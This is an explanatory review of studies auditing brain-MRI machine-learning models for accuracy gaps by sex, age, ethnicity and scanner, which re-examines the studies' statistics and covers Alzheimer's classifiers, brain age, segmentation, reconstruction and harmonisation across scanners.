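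The published p-value for the Alzheimer's sex gap, 0.002, does not seem to match the published effect size of 1.13. With five AUROCs for each sex, that effect size corresponds to a p-value of about 0.013, which is above the study's significance threshold of 0.01. The same calculation gives results close to the study's other p-values for sex, so either the p-value or the effect size may be a misprint.

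"Careful training" meant preparing the data better and searching systematically for good settings. The researchers filled in missing numbers with the median, marked which values had been missing, and rescaled skewed measurements. They did not harmonise the data. They then used AutoGluon, which tries many types of model and combines them into an ensemble. The ensembles had slightly higher AUROCs of 0.94, 0.81 and 0.63, and no significant differences between groups.

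To check that the improvement did not depend on the ensemble, Wang and colleagues gave the simple network the same preparation and tuning. The table gives the p-value for each comparison between groups, with the effect size, Cohen's f, in brackets. Here, Cohen's f is the spread of the groups' average AUROCs relative to the spread between test sets within a group.

| Groups compared by | Alzheimer's disease | Schizophrenia | Autism |
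|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.086 (0.69) | 0.710 (0.14) | 0.321 (0.37) |
| Age | 0.379 (0.47) | 0.173 (0.59) | 0.254 (0.51) |
| Race | 0.976 (0.06) | 0.776 (0.10) | Not given |
| Clinical study | 0.578 (0.36) | 0.0005 (1.27) | 0.818 (0.08) |

The only significant difference was between schizophrenia studies, and the researchers suggest that differences between the studies' patients could explain it. They did not compare scanners directly. Clinical studies recruit different people and often use different scanners, so the last row cannot separate scanner effects from patient effects.

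Preparation seems to have mattered more than tuning. Models with well-prepared data but little tuning had lower AUROCs and still no significant gaps. It isn't obvious why preparation had this effect, since most of the missing values were in clinical, genetic and cognitive data, which the models in the table did not use.

AUROC rose to 0.97 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.87 for schizophrenia and 0.66 for autism in ensembles that used those extra data, again with no significant gaps. The Alzheimer's result is partly circular, because the inputs included cognitive scores and doctors use cognitive tests to make the diagnosis.

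### How large a gap could the study have missed?

Wang and colleagues treated a gap as absent if its p-value was above 0.01. A strict threshold reduces the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, but it increases the risk of missing a real one. With five test sets, a difference between the sexes would need an effect size of about 1.2 to count as significant. The sex difference for Alzheimer's disease had an effect size of 0.69, the largest in the table apart from the difference between schizophrenia studies.

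The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the AUROCs for each group, which the paper shows only in a graph. They can be roughly converted to AUROC gaps by assuming that the published "±" figures are standard deviations across test sets, and that AUROC varied about one and a half times as much within each sex as it did overall. The Alzheimer's gap between the sexes would then be about 0.02, and any gap above about 0.04 would have been significant. The retrained network therefore probably did not have a gap as large as the 0.09 that Klingenberg and colleagues found.

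The autism result is much less informative. The retrained network's AUROC was 0.57, hardly better than guessing, and varied so much between test sets that only a gap of at least 0.13 between the sexes would have counted as significant. The small number of female participants probably raises that threshold. A test this weak would probably find no bias in most models, although the paper calls it "remarkable" that the ensemble showed none despite the imbalance in ABIDE.

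### A larger ADNI sample

*Parcel2Progression* (Venkatesh, Madarkar and Mopuri, 2026) compared groups in a much larger ADNI sample of 493 people with Alzheimer's disease and 1,210 healthy people. Its model divides a scan into 69 anatomical regions and summarises each one. A second stage combines the summaries from all of a person's visits. The researchers split the people into five folds and tested the model on each in turn. They describe its final predictions as "broadly stable" across sex, age and type of scanner.

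| Group | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| Men | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.05 |
| Aged 65 or under | 0.73 ± 0.12 | 0.87 ± 0.09 |
| Aged 66–75 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Aged 76–85 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.04 |
| Over 85 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.04 |

The "±" figures are standard deviations across the five folds. These results seem to be from the version of the model that uses one scan per person, which had an overall balanced accuracy of 84%. The version that combines visits reached 89%, higher than the table's figure for either sex. It is therefore unclear whether this second version works equally well for different groups.

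The researchers also measured gaps in error rates for each attribute.

| Attribute | Sensitivity gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |
| Age band | 0.19 ± 0.22 | 0.16 ± 0.03 |
| Scanner maker | 0.16 ± 0.09 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |
| Field strength | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.04 |

"Broadly stable" reasonably describes the results by sex. The average AUROC is the same for women and men, with a rough 95% interval for the gap of −0.06 to 0.06. The sensitivity gap is large, at 0.11, but it probably did not favour the same sex in every fold. If it had, balanced accuracy would have differed by at least 4 points, and it differed by about 2. The sensitivity gap between scanner makers is also close to what chance would produce with so few patients in each fold.

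### Is there a gap between age bands?

The description fits the age results less well. The average fold had about 99 people with the disease and 242 without. If these people were spread evenly across the four age bands and the model worked equally well in all of them, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.17 in sensitivity and 0.09 in false-positive rate between the bands with the highest and lowest rates.

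The observed sensitivity gap of 0.19 is therefore not evidence of a real difference. Its standard deviation across folds is larger than its average, and since the gap can't be negative, one or two folds must have had much larger gaps than the rest. A fold with only a few patients in one age band could easily produce such a large gap.

The false-positive gap is stronger evidence. At 0.16, it is nearly twice what chance would produce in the even case, and it varied little between folds. It probably reflects a real difference between age bands, although a very small band could inflate it. Venkatesh and colleagues do not give the size or false-positive rate of each band, so it isn't clear which ages had the most false positives.

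Balanced accuracy is lowest in the youngest band. It is 12 points lower for people aged 65 or under than for those aged 66–75, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a rough interval of −3 to 27. AUROC is instead lowest in the oldest band. It is 0.09 lower for people over 85 than for those aged 66–75, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.14. This was the largest gap among six possible comparisons, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller, but the interval still excludes zero after correcting for the number of comparisons.

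Performance plausibly drops in very old people, because healthy brains also shrink with age and so look more like patients' brains. Wang and colleagues' first network also had a lower AUROC for Alzheimer's disease in people over 80, who were not the smallest age group. But with better data preparation, they found no significant difference between age groups. In Venkatesh and colleagues' study, a simpler classifier trained on the same model's features had an AUROC only 0.03 lower for people over 85 (0.90) than for those aged 66–75 (0.93). The gap between age groups therefore depends partly on how developers build the classifier.

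For the other two diseases, the first network in Wang and colleagues' study had lower AUROCs for schizophrenia in people over 35 and autism in people under 20. These gaps were also no longer significant after retraining.

### Fairness scores without accuracy by sex

Neufang and colleagues asked whether standard methods for reducing bias would help. Their September 2026 study used 757 people from ADNI, 600 with mild cognitive impairment and 157 with Alzheimer's disease, and included no healthy participants. They trained four types of model to tell the two conditions apart.

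The study is weaker evidence about brain MRI than the others because only 52 of its 129 variables were brain volumes. Many of the rest were answers to cognitive tests or questions about daily life. In the model whose predictors the researchers examined most closely, total scores on such tests were among the strongest. If that model worked less well for one sex, the tests could be the reason.

Before any correction, balanced accuracy ranged from 85% to 88%. The paper does not report it separately for women and men, but does report several fairness scores. One is the equalised-odds difference, for which zero means no gap. It was −0.04 for logistic regression, the simplest model, and −0.19 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers tested the models on 30% of the people, which would include only about 20 women and 27 men with Alzheimer's disease, so the 95% interval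 for logistic regression was wide, from −0.19 to 0.13.

Neufang and colleagues conclude that the corrections substantially reduced disparities between the sexes without loss of performance, but their results do not support so strong a claim. In one of the main results, disparate impact, the ratio between the shares of each sex with a positive outcome, changed from 1.167 to 0.823. Since a ratio of 1 means parity, the correction moved it from 17% above parity to 18% below, reversing the imbalance without reducing it.

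The best correction for logistic regression raised balanced accuracy from 85% to 88% and brought the equalised-odds difference from −0.036 to −0.003. But it reclassified only eight people, and the change is much smaller than the interval around the original score.

Another model used adversarial debiasing, which penalises a network if a second network can guess a person's sex from its output or internal features. Its balanced accuracy was 88.9%, which the abstract describes as the highest, although a random forest with a different correction reached 89.3%. The adversarially trained network gave nearly equal shares of women and men a positive result, but its equalised-odds difference, which compares error rates between the sexes, was −0.165, further from zero than that of uncorrected logistic regression. The researchers chose this network, partly for its fairness scores, from 100 versions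 that differed only in their random starting point. If they used the test set to choose, the results probably overstate its accuracy and fairness.

### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement between the two 2023 studies comes from their different standards of evidence. Klingenberg and colleagues counted 50 results for each sex, from five networks on each of ten data splits, while Wang and colleagues counted five and required a p-value below 0.01. If the five networks on each split had produced identical results, Klingenberg and colleagues would have had only ten separate results for each sex, and the p-value for the same gap in balanced accuracy would have been about 0.04, above Wang and colleagues' threshold.

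The studies' estimates also conflict less than their conclusions. An AUROC advantage for women of 0.01 to 0.06 would fit the rough intervals for both Klingenberg and colleagues' networks and Venkatesh and colleagues' model. The gap of about 0.02 estimated for Wang and colleagues' retrained network would fit too, if it also favoured women. This overlap may be a coincidence, because the intervals are wide and the studies used different models.

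Using measurements instead of whole images does not explain well why only some models show a sex gap. Wang and colleagues' first network used measurements and did better for women, while Venkatesh and colleagues' model used whole images and had the same average AUROC for both sexes. Pooling cohorts also seems unnecessary for avoiding a gap, since Venkatesh and colleagues trained their model on ADNI alone.

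Sample size is a more likely factor. Venkatesh and colleagues had almost four times as many people as Klingenberg and colleagues. Klingenberg and colleagues suggest that more data might help with the greater variation among men, and a small training set may contain too few examples of less common patterns of shrinkage. However, the two studies also selected people differently. Klingenberg and colleagues excluded healthy people who later became impaired and matched women and men by age. Venkatesh and colleagues did neither, so an age difference between the women and men in their sample could have hidden or reduced a gap between the sexes.

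The choice of measure matters little for the 2023 studies, because Klingenberg and colleagues found a gap in both AUROC and balanced accuracy. It matters more for Neufang and colleagues' study, where the same model looks fair by one measure and unfair by another.

### How much rests on ADNI

Three of the four studies compared the sexes only in ADNI. Wang and colleagues' Alzheimer's data also included people from the University of Pennsylvania and from AIBL, an Australian study of ageing, but the paper does not give separate results by sex for either. The same volunteers may appear in all four studies, so their results are not independent.

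A bias in how ADNI's patients were diagnosed would affect every study that uses them. Neufang and colleagues point out that women's better verbal memory can hide early impairment and delay a diagnosis. If this happened in ADNI, women would have had more brain shrinkage by the time doctors diagnosed them, and their disease would be easier for a classifier to detect. The classifier's higher accuracy for women would then partly reflect late diagnosis, and might not extend to women in the early stages of the disease.

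Some other cohorts have too few patients to test for the gap. Detecting a gap in sensitivity as large as Klingenberg and colleagues' would take about 167 patients of each sex, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Venkatesh and colleagues also tested their model on AIBL, but they didn't compare groups there, and the sample had only 104 people with Alzheimer's disease in total. Their ADNI sample is probably large enough, with more than 200 patients of each sex if the split is the same as in Neufang and colleagues' study. Combining the five folds would measure the gap between the sexes much more precisely than averaging the gaps from each fold.

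## Brain age, behaviour, segmentation and reconstruction compared by group

A disease classifier is either right or wrong about each person, so doing worse for one group means being wrong more often. Models that return a number, an outline or an image can be wrong in more than one way, so whether researchers find a gap between groups depends partly on which kind of error they measure. A brain age model may miss by more years in one group than another, or its errors may be the same size in both groups but always in the same direction in one. A model that predicts test scores can rank people correctly and still predict scores that are too low for a whole group. An outline can overlap well with an expert's and still be too small, and a reconstructed image can be accurate by one measure and poor by another.

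### Brain age by ethnicity and sex

Piçarra and Glocker (2023), in *Analysing race and sex bias in brain age prediction*, trained a network on 1,215 scans of healthy volunteers from IXI and Cam-CAN, a study of ageing in Cambridge. They tested it on 42,786 people from UK Biobank, grouped by sex and as White, Black or Asian, and left out 507 people with mixed or other backgrounds. Only 286 test participants were Black and 576 were Asian.

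The researchers compared absolute errors in everyone and then in random samples of 126 people from each of the six groups. The table gives their p-values, and the last column converts these into rough gap sizes, in standard deviations of the ranked errors.

| Groups compared | p-value, everyone | p-value, equal samples | Rough size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁸ | 0.008 | 0.22 and 0.19 |
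| Black and White | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.14 and 0.20 |
| Black and Asian | 0.0015 | 0.013 | 0.23 and 0.22 |
| White and Asian | 0.022 | 0.76 | 0.10 and 0.03 |

The p-value for sex in the full test set is extremely small, but the gap between the sexes is about as large as the one between Black and White participants. The p-values differ almost entirely because the sex comparison includes more people. With tens of thousands of people in each group, a test can detect a gap far too small to affect care, such as the 0.2-year sex gap in Juglan and colleagues' UK Biobank results.

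Piçarra and Glocker report that errors in predicted brain age differ by 1 to 2 years between ethnic groups and are largest for Black men. They argue that this could matter, citing an earlier finding that each extra year of predicted brain age was associated with a 6.1% higher risk of death among people in their seventies. Two extra years would correspond to a risk about 13% higher.

That comparison only works if the errors mostly go in one direction. Suppose a model misses by +3 and −3 years for two people in one group, and by +5 and −5 years for two people in another. The average error size is 2 years larger in the second group, but neither group looks older than it is on average. Larger errors in both directions make individual predictions less reliable, while a shift in one direction would make a whole group look unhealthy. Piçarra and Glocker's main results do not distinguish between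 the two.

Their suggested explanation for the gaps, that the network did worse on groups that were rare in the training data, is also more convincing for ethnicity than for sex. IXI included only 14 Black participants, but men made up 48% of the training data.

More varied training data may help models perform more equally across groups. In *Assessing demographic bias in brain age prediction models*, Gravina, Pontillo and colleagues (2026) used scans of 7,480 healthy people to compare several training methods, including training on a single racial group. The most balanced model was a network that also takes demographic information as input. On an external test set, its average error was 2.94 ± 0.07 years for 2,162 White people, 2.91 ± 0.16 for 694 Black people and 3.34 ± 0.17 for 338 Asian people.

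If the "±" figures are standard errors, the 95% interval for the Black–White gap is about −0.4 to 0.3 years, which is good evidence against a gap of 1 to 2 years in this model. The Asian–White gap of 0.4 years has an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.8 years, so it is probably real but small. The study found evidence of bias across the models it compared, so these results describe the best case.

A model given patients' race can learn a separate baseline for each racial group, which would correct an average error but could also hide a real difference in brain health. Including race may also fail to remove the gap between groups. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024) studied normative models, which work like growth charts and measure how far a person's brain structure departs from what is typical. The departures differed between racial groups in two datasets, even when the model included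 race as a predictor.

Developers can also train a separate model for each group if they have enough data. *Derivation of machine learning brain aging biomarkers* (Honnorat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models for women and men, using functional scans from 40,414 people, and reports that this improved the predictions. Few datasets have enough Black or Asian participants to do the same by ethnicity.

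### Four public models and a larger gap by age

*Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* (2026) tested four publicly available models on healthy people from four cohorts, including ADNI and a study of long COVID. It reports the direction of errors, so a positive figure means that the model overestimates age. The first column of figures gives the average size of the error, with the cohorts weighted equally. The last column gives the effect of ethnicity in ADNI, the only cohort that recorded it.

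| Model | Size of error (years) | Average error, ages 20–29 | Ages 50–59 | Ages 80–89 | Effect of ethnicity (f²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA | 12.4 | +14.3 | −6.3 | −18.3 | 0.00 |
| DeepBrainNet | 6.2 | +8.6 | −1.3 | −8.4 | 0.00 |
| Pyment | 3.9 | +1.8 | −1.9 | −6.9 | 0.06 |
| BrainAgeNeXt | 3.7 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −4.4 | 0.04 |

Three of the models overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, because their predictions shift towards the middle of the age range they trained on. Pyment would typically put a healthy 85-year-old at about 78. If disease had aged an 85-year-old's brain by seven years, the prediction would look normal. BrainAgeNeXt's errors vary much less with age, but it also underestimates the ages of people in their eighties.

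Some of this may be a real difference rather than error, because the healthy ADNI volunteers had smaller ventricles than is typical for their age, and their brains may have been younger than average. Comparing patients with healthy people from the same cohort and adjusting for age partly avoids the problem. In ADNI, this comparison showed that all four models gave higher brain ages to people with mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease than to healthy participants.

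Ethnicity had a statistically significant effect in Pyment and BrainAgeNeXt, and the paper describes both effects as small. Its measure, f² (the square of Cohen's f), compares explained with unexplained variance, which makes it a poor guide to how much a small group is affected. Suppose a tenth of the participants belong to one group, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 4 years, and that group's average error differs from everyone else's by 2.5 years. Then

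f² = 0.1 × 0.9 × 2.5² / 4² = 0.035

A shift of 2.5 years is a small effect by the usual convention, but it could change how a doctor interprets a patient's result. The f² values for Pyment and BrainAgeNeXt are therefore compatible with a shift of a year or more in a minority group. BrainAgeNeXt's results for Black participants differed significantly from those for White, Hispanic and Asian participants.

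The zeros for the other two models are not reassuring either, because their predictions vary so much for other reasons that a shift of the same number of years would explain a smaller share of the variance. The study found no link between the errors and years of education in the two cohorts that recorded education.

### Predicting behaviour from brain function

Researchers also train models to predict test scores and questionnaire answers from functional MRI. The usual input is functional connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in one brain region rises and falls with activity in another. *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) tested such models on 948 adults aged 22 to 37 from the Human Connectome Project (HCP) and 5,351 children aged 9 to 11 from the US study ABCD. For testing,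 it paired African Americans with white Americans who were similar in behavioural scores and in characteristics such as age, sex and head movement in the scanner.

Models trained on everyone, most of whom were white, had significantly smaller errors for white Americans on 42 of the 51 measures in adults, and for African Americans on none. In children, they did better for white Americans on 20 of 36 measures and for African Americans on five. A second type of model gave similar results.

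The researchers then used the children's data to test whether the mix of people in training caused the difference in accuracy between groups. They trained one model on African Americans only, another on the same number of white Americans, and a third on equal numbers of both. The table shows how many measures each model predicted better for one group than for the other.

| Training data | Better for white Americans | Better for African Americans | No significant difference |
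|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans only | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal numbers of both | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| African Americans only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

Training the model on data from African Americans improved its predictions for them, but it still did better for white Americans on more than twice as many measures as it did for African Americans. The shortage of African Americans in ordinary training data can therefore explain only part of the gap.

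These counts need a large caveat because the models could barely predict most of the measures for anyone. When trained on everyone, they reached a correlation above 0.15 between predicted and true scores on only six measures in adults and ten in children. A correlation of 0.15 explains about 2% of the variation in scores. White Americans had significantly smaller errors on five of the six adult measures but only four of the ten child measures. African Americans had smaller errors on one of the child measures. On these more predictable measures, the evidence for a gap is therefore much stronger in adults than in children.

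The choice of accuracy measure can also change which group a model appears to predict better. Li and colleagues mainly used a measure based on squared error, but many studies in this field use correlation. Suppose three people in group A have true scores of 4, 6 and 8, and so do three people in group B. A model predicts 5, 7 and 7 for group A and 2, 4 and 6 for group B. The correlation is 0.87 in group A and 1 in group B, but the average squared error is 1 in group A and 4 in group B. Every prediction in group B is two points too low, and a constant error like this doesn't affect correlation.

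The two metrics led to inconsistent conclusions for 13 behavioural measures in adults and five in children. In about half of these cases, the predictions for African Americans as a group were shifted further from their true scores. For some of the adult measures, African Americans' true scores also varied more, which raises the squared error even without a shift.

The direction of the errors is the most worrying result. Compared with white American children, the models tended to predict African American children's scores too low on cognitive tests and too high on measures of social problems, rule-breaking and aggression. If used on individuals, such a model would make African American children seem less able and more troubled than they are. These models are too inaccurate to use on individuals, but a more accurate one could have the same fault.

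Pairing similar people makes the comparison fairer but less representative. Li and colleagues note that pairing left out African Americans with little education and highly educated white Americans, so the gap in the whole population could be larger or smaller.

### Outlining a small brain structure

Researchers usually score segmentation by its Dice overlap with an expert's outline. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues, 2025) compared three deep networks with ANTs, an older method that aligns several expert-labelled scans (atlases) to a new scan and combines their labels by a weighted vote. Each method outlined the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in each half of the brain, in adults aged 22 to 35 from HCP. One neuroanatomist had outlined it by hand in every scan.

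An earlier study varied the mix of sex and race in the training data, whereas Danaee and colleagues trained on one group at a time. They trained each method four times, on only Black women, Black men, white women or white men, and tested every version on 19 or 20 people from each group. The table shows the change in Dice overlap when the training group matches the test subject's group, for the right and left sides of the brain.

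| Method | Race matches, sex does not | Sex matches, race does not | Extra change if both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTs | +0.021, +0.022 | −0.005, −0.005 | +0.008, +0.011 |
| UNesT | +0.008, +0.011 | +0.004, +0.002 | +0.012, +0.014 |
| CoTr | +0.002, 0.000 | +0.003, −0.001 | +0.004, +0.009 |
| nnU-Net | 0.000, 0.000 | −0.001, +0.001 | +0.006, +0.007 |

Matching sex alone made no significant difference to any method. Matching race clearly helped ANTs and helped UNesT a little. It had no detectable effect on nnU-Net, and the 95% interval, which extends only about 0.006 to either side of zero, rules out an effect as large as the one in ANTs. Even the ANTs effect of 0.02 is modest when the overlap is around 0.8.

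Most of the accuracy that ANTs lost with mismatched atlases was in white people outlined using Black people's atlases. With atlases from Black men, its overlap on the right side was 0.80 for Black women but only 0.76 for white men and 0.74 for white women. With atlases from white women, it was 0.80 to 0.82 in all four test groups. In practice, atlases are more likely to come from white people, and this study found little sign that Black people would then get less accurate outlines.

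Danaee and colleagues also tried 40 atlases, ten from each group, and the gap widened. On the right side, the overlap was 0.84 for Black women and 0.74 for white women. They take this as evidence that balancing the atlases does not guarantee fairness. But the standard deviation was 0.18 for white women and only 0.03 for Black women. If ANTs had failed completely on one of the 19 white women and scored about 0.79 on the rest, the average and standard deviation would nearly match the published ones. One failed segmentation may therefore account for most of the gap.

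Equal overlap across groups does not guarantee equally good volumes. In the hand-drawn outlines, the volume of the nucleus accumbens differed significantly between Black and white participants. In the automated outlines, that difference was no longer significant, except on the left side with one version of CoTr. It wasn't significant even with nnU-Net, whose overlap didn't depend on race. A study comparing volumes from the automated outlines would probably have missed a difference that an expert could measure.

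One likely reason is that the automated volumes varied less from person to person than the hand-drawn ones, which suggests that the methods estimated unusual volumes as closer to the average than they were. However, differences between the sexes mostly remained, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The hand-drawn outlines could also be part of the problem, because one person drew them all and the study had no second expert's outlines to compare them with.

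### Brain tumours: how much do demographics explain?

Outlining tumours differs from outlining healthy structures because tumours vary much more. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-source tumour models on patients with glioma, a common type of brain tumour, at two US hospitals. After it excluded patients whose expert outlines contained only swelling, 344 men and 232 women remained. It did not analyse race.

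Sex, age, hospital dataset, tumour grade, molecular diagnosis and how much of the tumour surgeons removed together explained 2–28% of the variation in how accurately each model outlined tumours, depending on the accuracy measure and the part of the tumour. Differences between patients, including unrecorded ones, accounted for 31–72% of the variation, compared with 4–22% for differences between models.

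Most of the explained variation in segmentation accuracy came from the disease rather than demographics. For the part of the tumour that does not take up contrast dye, Dice overlap was 1.37 standard deviations lower in other gliomas than in glioblastoma, the most common type in the data. Overlap was also lower in patients who only had a biopsy. Surgery came after the scan, so it can't have caused the errors. Ruffle and colleagues suggest that tumours with unclear edges are harder both to outline and to remove.

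Sex and age had much smaller effects. Overlap for the whole tumour was 0.13 standard deviations higher in men, and 0.06 lower for each standard deviation of age. By a rough calculation, sex and age each explain about 0.4% of the variation in overlap. Ruffle and colleagues call the sex effect "detectable", but the probability that overlap is higher in men was 97%, just below their threshold of 97.5%. The age effect did not reach the threshold either.

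The paper also ranks the models for equity, meaning how evenly accuracy is spread across individual patients, using measures from economics such as the Gini coefficient. Newer models generally ranked higher. The ranking does not compare groups, so a model could rank highly and still have a gap in accuracy between women and men.

The small effects of sex and age are reassuring but not conclusive. Some test patients were probably also in the training data for some of the models, since both came from the same series of public competitions. This overlap could hide a gap between groups, as repeated scans could. About 90% of the patients had glioblastoma, so the study also provides little evidence on whether sex or age matters in other gliomas.

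### Image quality by sex and age

Errors in reconstruction can affect any later analysis of the image. In *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2023) took complete scans from OASIS, removed part of the raw data to imitate a faster scan, and trained a network to restore the full image. They used 132 people for training and validation and 30 for testing, and repeated this over five splits. The test set had equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers from each of three age bands.

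Two measures were used to compare each restored image with the original. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the brightest possible signal with the average squared error, on a logarithmic scale in decibels. For both, a higher value means the restored image is closer to the original.

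The researchers also tested two ways of rebalancing. In the first, they trained on equal numbers of people from each combination of sex and age band, and in the second, they also balanced each small batch of images the network processed. The table gives SSIM followed by PSNR. Most of the women's figures were calculated from the other rows, given that half of the test participants were women.

| Group | Ordinary training | Balanced training set | Balanced batches |
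|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.876; 8.0 | 0.876; 8.0 | 0.871; 7.8 |
| Men | 0.868; 7.5 | 0.870; 7.5 | 0.864; 7.3 |
| Under 40 | 0.876; 8.7 | 0.877; 8.7 | 0.872; 8.5 |
| 40 to 65 | 0.874; 7.9 | 0.875; 7.9 | 0.869; 7.6 |
| Over 65 | 0.867; 6.7 | 0.867; 6.7 | 0.861; 6.4 |

Image quality was significantly better for women than for men, and declined with age. Rebalancing the data did little to close these gaps. Balancing the training set left every group's results almost unchanged, and balancing the batches as well made the images slightly worse for every group. Du and colleagues conclude that data imbalance is not the main cause, and suspect differences in anatomy, such as head size and brain shrinkage.

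It is unclear whether the gaps matter. The youngest and oldest groups differ by only 0.009 in SSIM, which Du and colleagues say may not be clinically meaningful. They differ by 2 decibels in PSNR, which would mean about 60% more squared error in the oldest group. But the PSNR values are strangely low. A value of 8 decibels implies a typical error of about 40% of the maximum brightness, which is hard to reconcile with an SSIM of 0.87. How the researchers scaled the images may have affected the figures, so SSIM is probably more reliable here.

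The age gap may also partly reflect disease, because about a quarter of the people in OASIS had Alzheimer's disease and the researchers did not separate them from the healthy participants. Du and colleagues warn that even small differences in image quality could lead to errors in later segmentation or diagnosis, but they did not test this by running a segmentation model or a classifier on the restored images.

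## Gaps between scanners

Most hospitals scan both women and men, but many have machines from only one maker. If a model does worse on GE scans than on Siemens scans, the machines may be the cause, or the hospitals with GE machines may have patients whose disease is harder to detect.

IXI, one of the external cohorts in Juglan and colleagues' study, is an extreme case because each of its three London sites used a different scanner. *Hybrid eTFCE-GRF* (2026), a paper on statistical methods for brain images, reports that Guy's Hospital scanned 314 people on a 1.5 tesla Philips machine, Hammersmith Hospital scanned 181 on a 3 tesla Philips machine, and the Institute of Psychiatry scanned 68 on a 1.5 tesla GE machine. Any comparison of GE with Philips at 1.5 tesla is also a comparison of the Institute of Psychiatry with Guy's, so no analysis of IXI alone can separate the effect of the scanner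 maker from the effect of the site. The Saudi study of brain volumes described earlier, *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements*, has a similar problem because its 1.5 and 3 tesla machines also differed in maker and pulse sequence.

Separating scanner effects from other differences between hospitals would take more hospitals, because adding patients from the same hospitals doesn't average out those differences. Suppose a model's sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to the scanner. With one hospital per scanner maker, the standard error of the sensitivity gap between makers is at least 5 × √(1 + 1) = 7.1 points, however many patients each hospital scans. With ten hospitals per maker, the minimum falls to 5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 2.2 points.

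### Matching and stratifying patients

In this invented example, a model detects mild disease in 60% of patients and severe disease in 90%, whatever the scanner.

| Patients detected | GE hospital | Siemens hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Severe disease | 27 of 30 (90%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Everyone | 69 of 100 (69%) | 81 of 100 (81%) |

The overall gap of 12 points comes entirely from the mix of patients. An auditor who stratifies by severity, comparing the hospitals separately for mild and severe disease, will find no gap. An auditor who matches patients by severity, for example by taking 30 mild and 30 severe cases from each hospital, will find a sensitivity of 75% at both. Matching gives a single figure, but here it discards 80 of the 200 patients.

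Both methods can show that recorded differences between patients explain a gap, but they can't prove that a remaining gap comes from the scanner, because the hospitals may differ in ways nobody recorded, such as how early family doctors refer people. Auditors should avoid matching on measurements taken from the scans. If one machine makes every brain look 8% larger, matching on brain volume will pair people whose brains differ in size.

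Small groups are another problem. *Deep learning-based detection and segmentation of diffusion abnormalities in acute ischemic stroke* compared how well several models outlined strokes in different groups of patients, and found mostly consistent performance across scanner makers and field strengths. Two models had a significantly lower Dice overlap on GE than on Siemens scans (p = 0.02 and 0.04), but the test set had few GE scans. With at least four models and six attributes, about one p-value below 0.05 would be expected by chance. The comparison also split patients by only one attribute at a time, so it could not show whether the GE patients had smaller strokes, which tend to have lower overlap.

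A hospital that replaces its scanner offers a better comparison, because it usually still serves the same population. *The Relationship of Serum Macrophage Inhibitory Cytokine*, a study of a blood protein in older people, switched from one Philips 3 tesla machine to another partway through. The 276 people scanned on the old machine and the 230 scanned on the new one were similar in age, sex and education, and their grey matter volumes did not differ significantly (p = 0.90). With groups of this size, that result rules out a shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. This was an easy test, though, because the two machines had the same maker, field strength and settings.

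### Scanning the same people on several machines

The strongest design is to scan the same volunteers on every scanner. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) used it in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* to divide the differences between sites into measurement bias, which comes from the scanner and protocol, and sampling bias, which comes from who each site recruits. They scanned nine healthy men at 12 sites, on machines from three makers, and combined the results with functional scans of patients and healthy people from nine of those sites.

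Their model treats each measurement of functional connectivity as a sum:

site's own participant = average + measurement bias + sampling bias + effect of any disorder + noise

traveller = average + measurement bias + traveller's own difference + noise

Measurement bias affects the scans of both the travellers and each site's own volunteers, but the travellers are the same people at every site, so their scans can be used to estimate it separately from sampling bias. Suppose healthy volunteers at site A have an average connectivity 0.05 higher than those at site B. If the travellers' average is 0.02 higher at A, measurement bias accounts for 0.02 of the difference and sampling bias for the other 0.03.

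Yamashita and colleagues found that each type of bias affected connectivity at least as much as psychiatric disorders did. The sites also seemed to draw participants from different subpopulations, so recruiting more people at the same few sites would not give a representative sample.

A travelling study, which scans the same people on different machines, can show whether changing the machine and protocol changes a model's output. An auditor could run a classifier on each participant's scans and count how often the result switches between healthy and diseased, after allowing for variation between repeat scans on one machine. But a study of nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 cannot measure how often a dementia classifier misses dementia, or whether the scanner matters more in an older brain.

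*Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) notes that such studies are also expensive and therefore small. The survey's example is Warrington and colleagues' dataset, in which 20 healthy volunteers were scanned on six machines. A cheaper design sends each person to only some of the sites and links the sites through the people they have in common. *Traveling Subject-Informed Harmonization Increases Reliability of Brain Diffusion Tensor and Neurite Mapping* describes a project in which 75 people each visited five or six of the 13 sites.

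*Enhanced detection of cortical atrophy in Alzheimer's disease using structural MRI* compared brain shrinkage at 1.5 and 3 tesla within each diagnostic group, in people scanned at both field strengths. Running a classifier on both scans from each person would show directly whether the change of scanner makes it miss more patients.

### The A4-MR study

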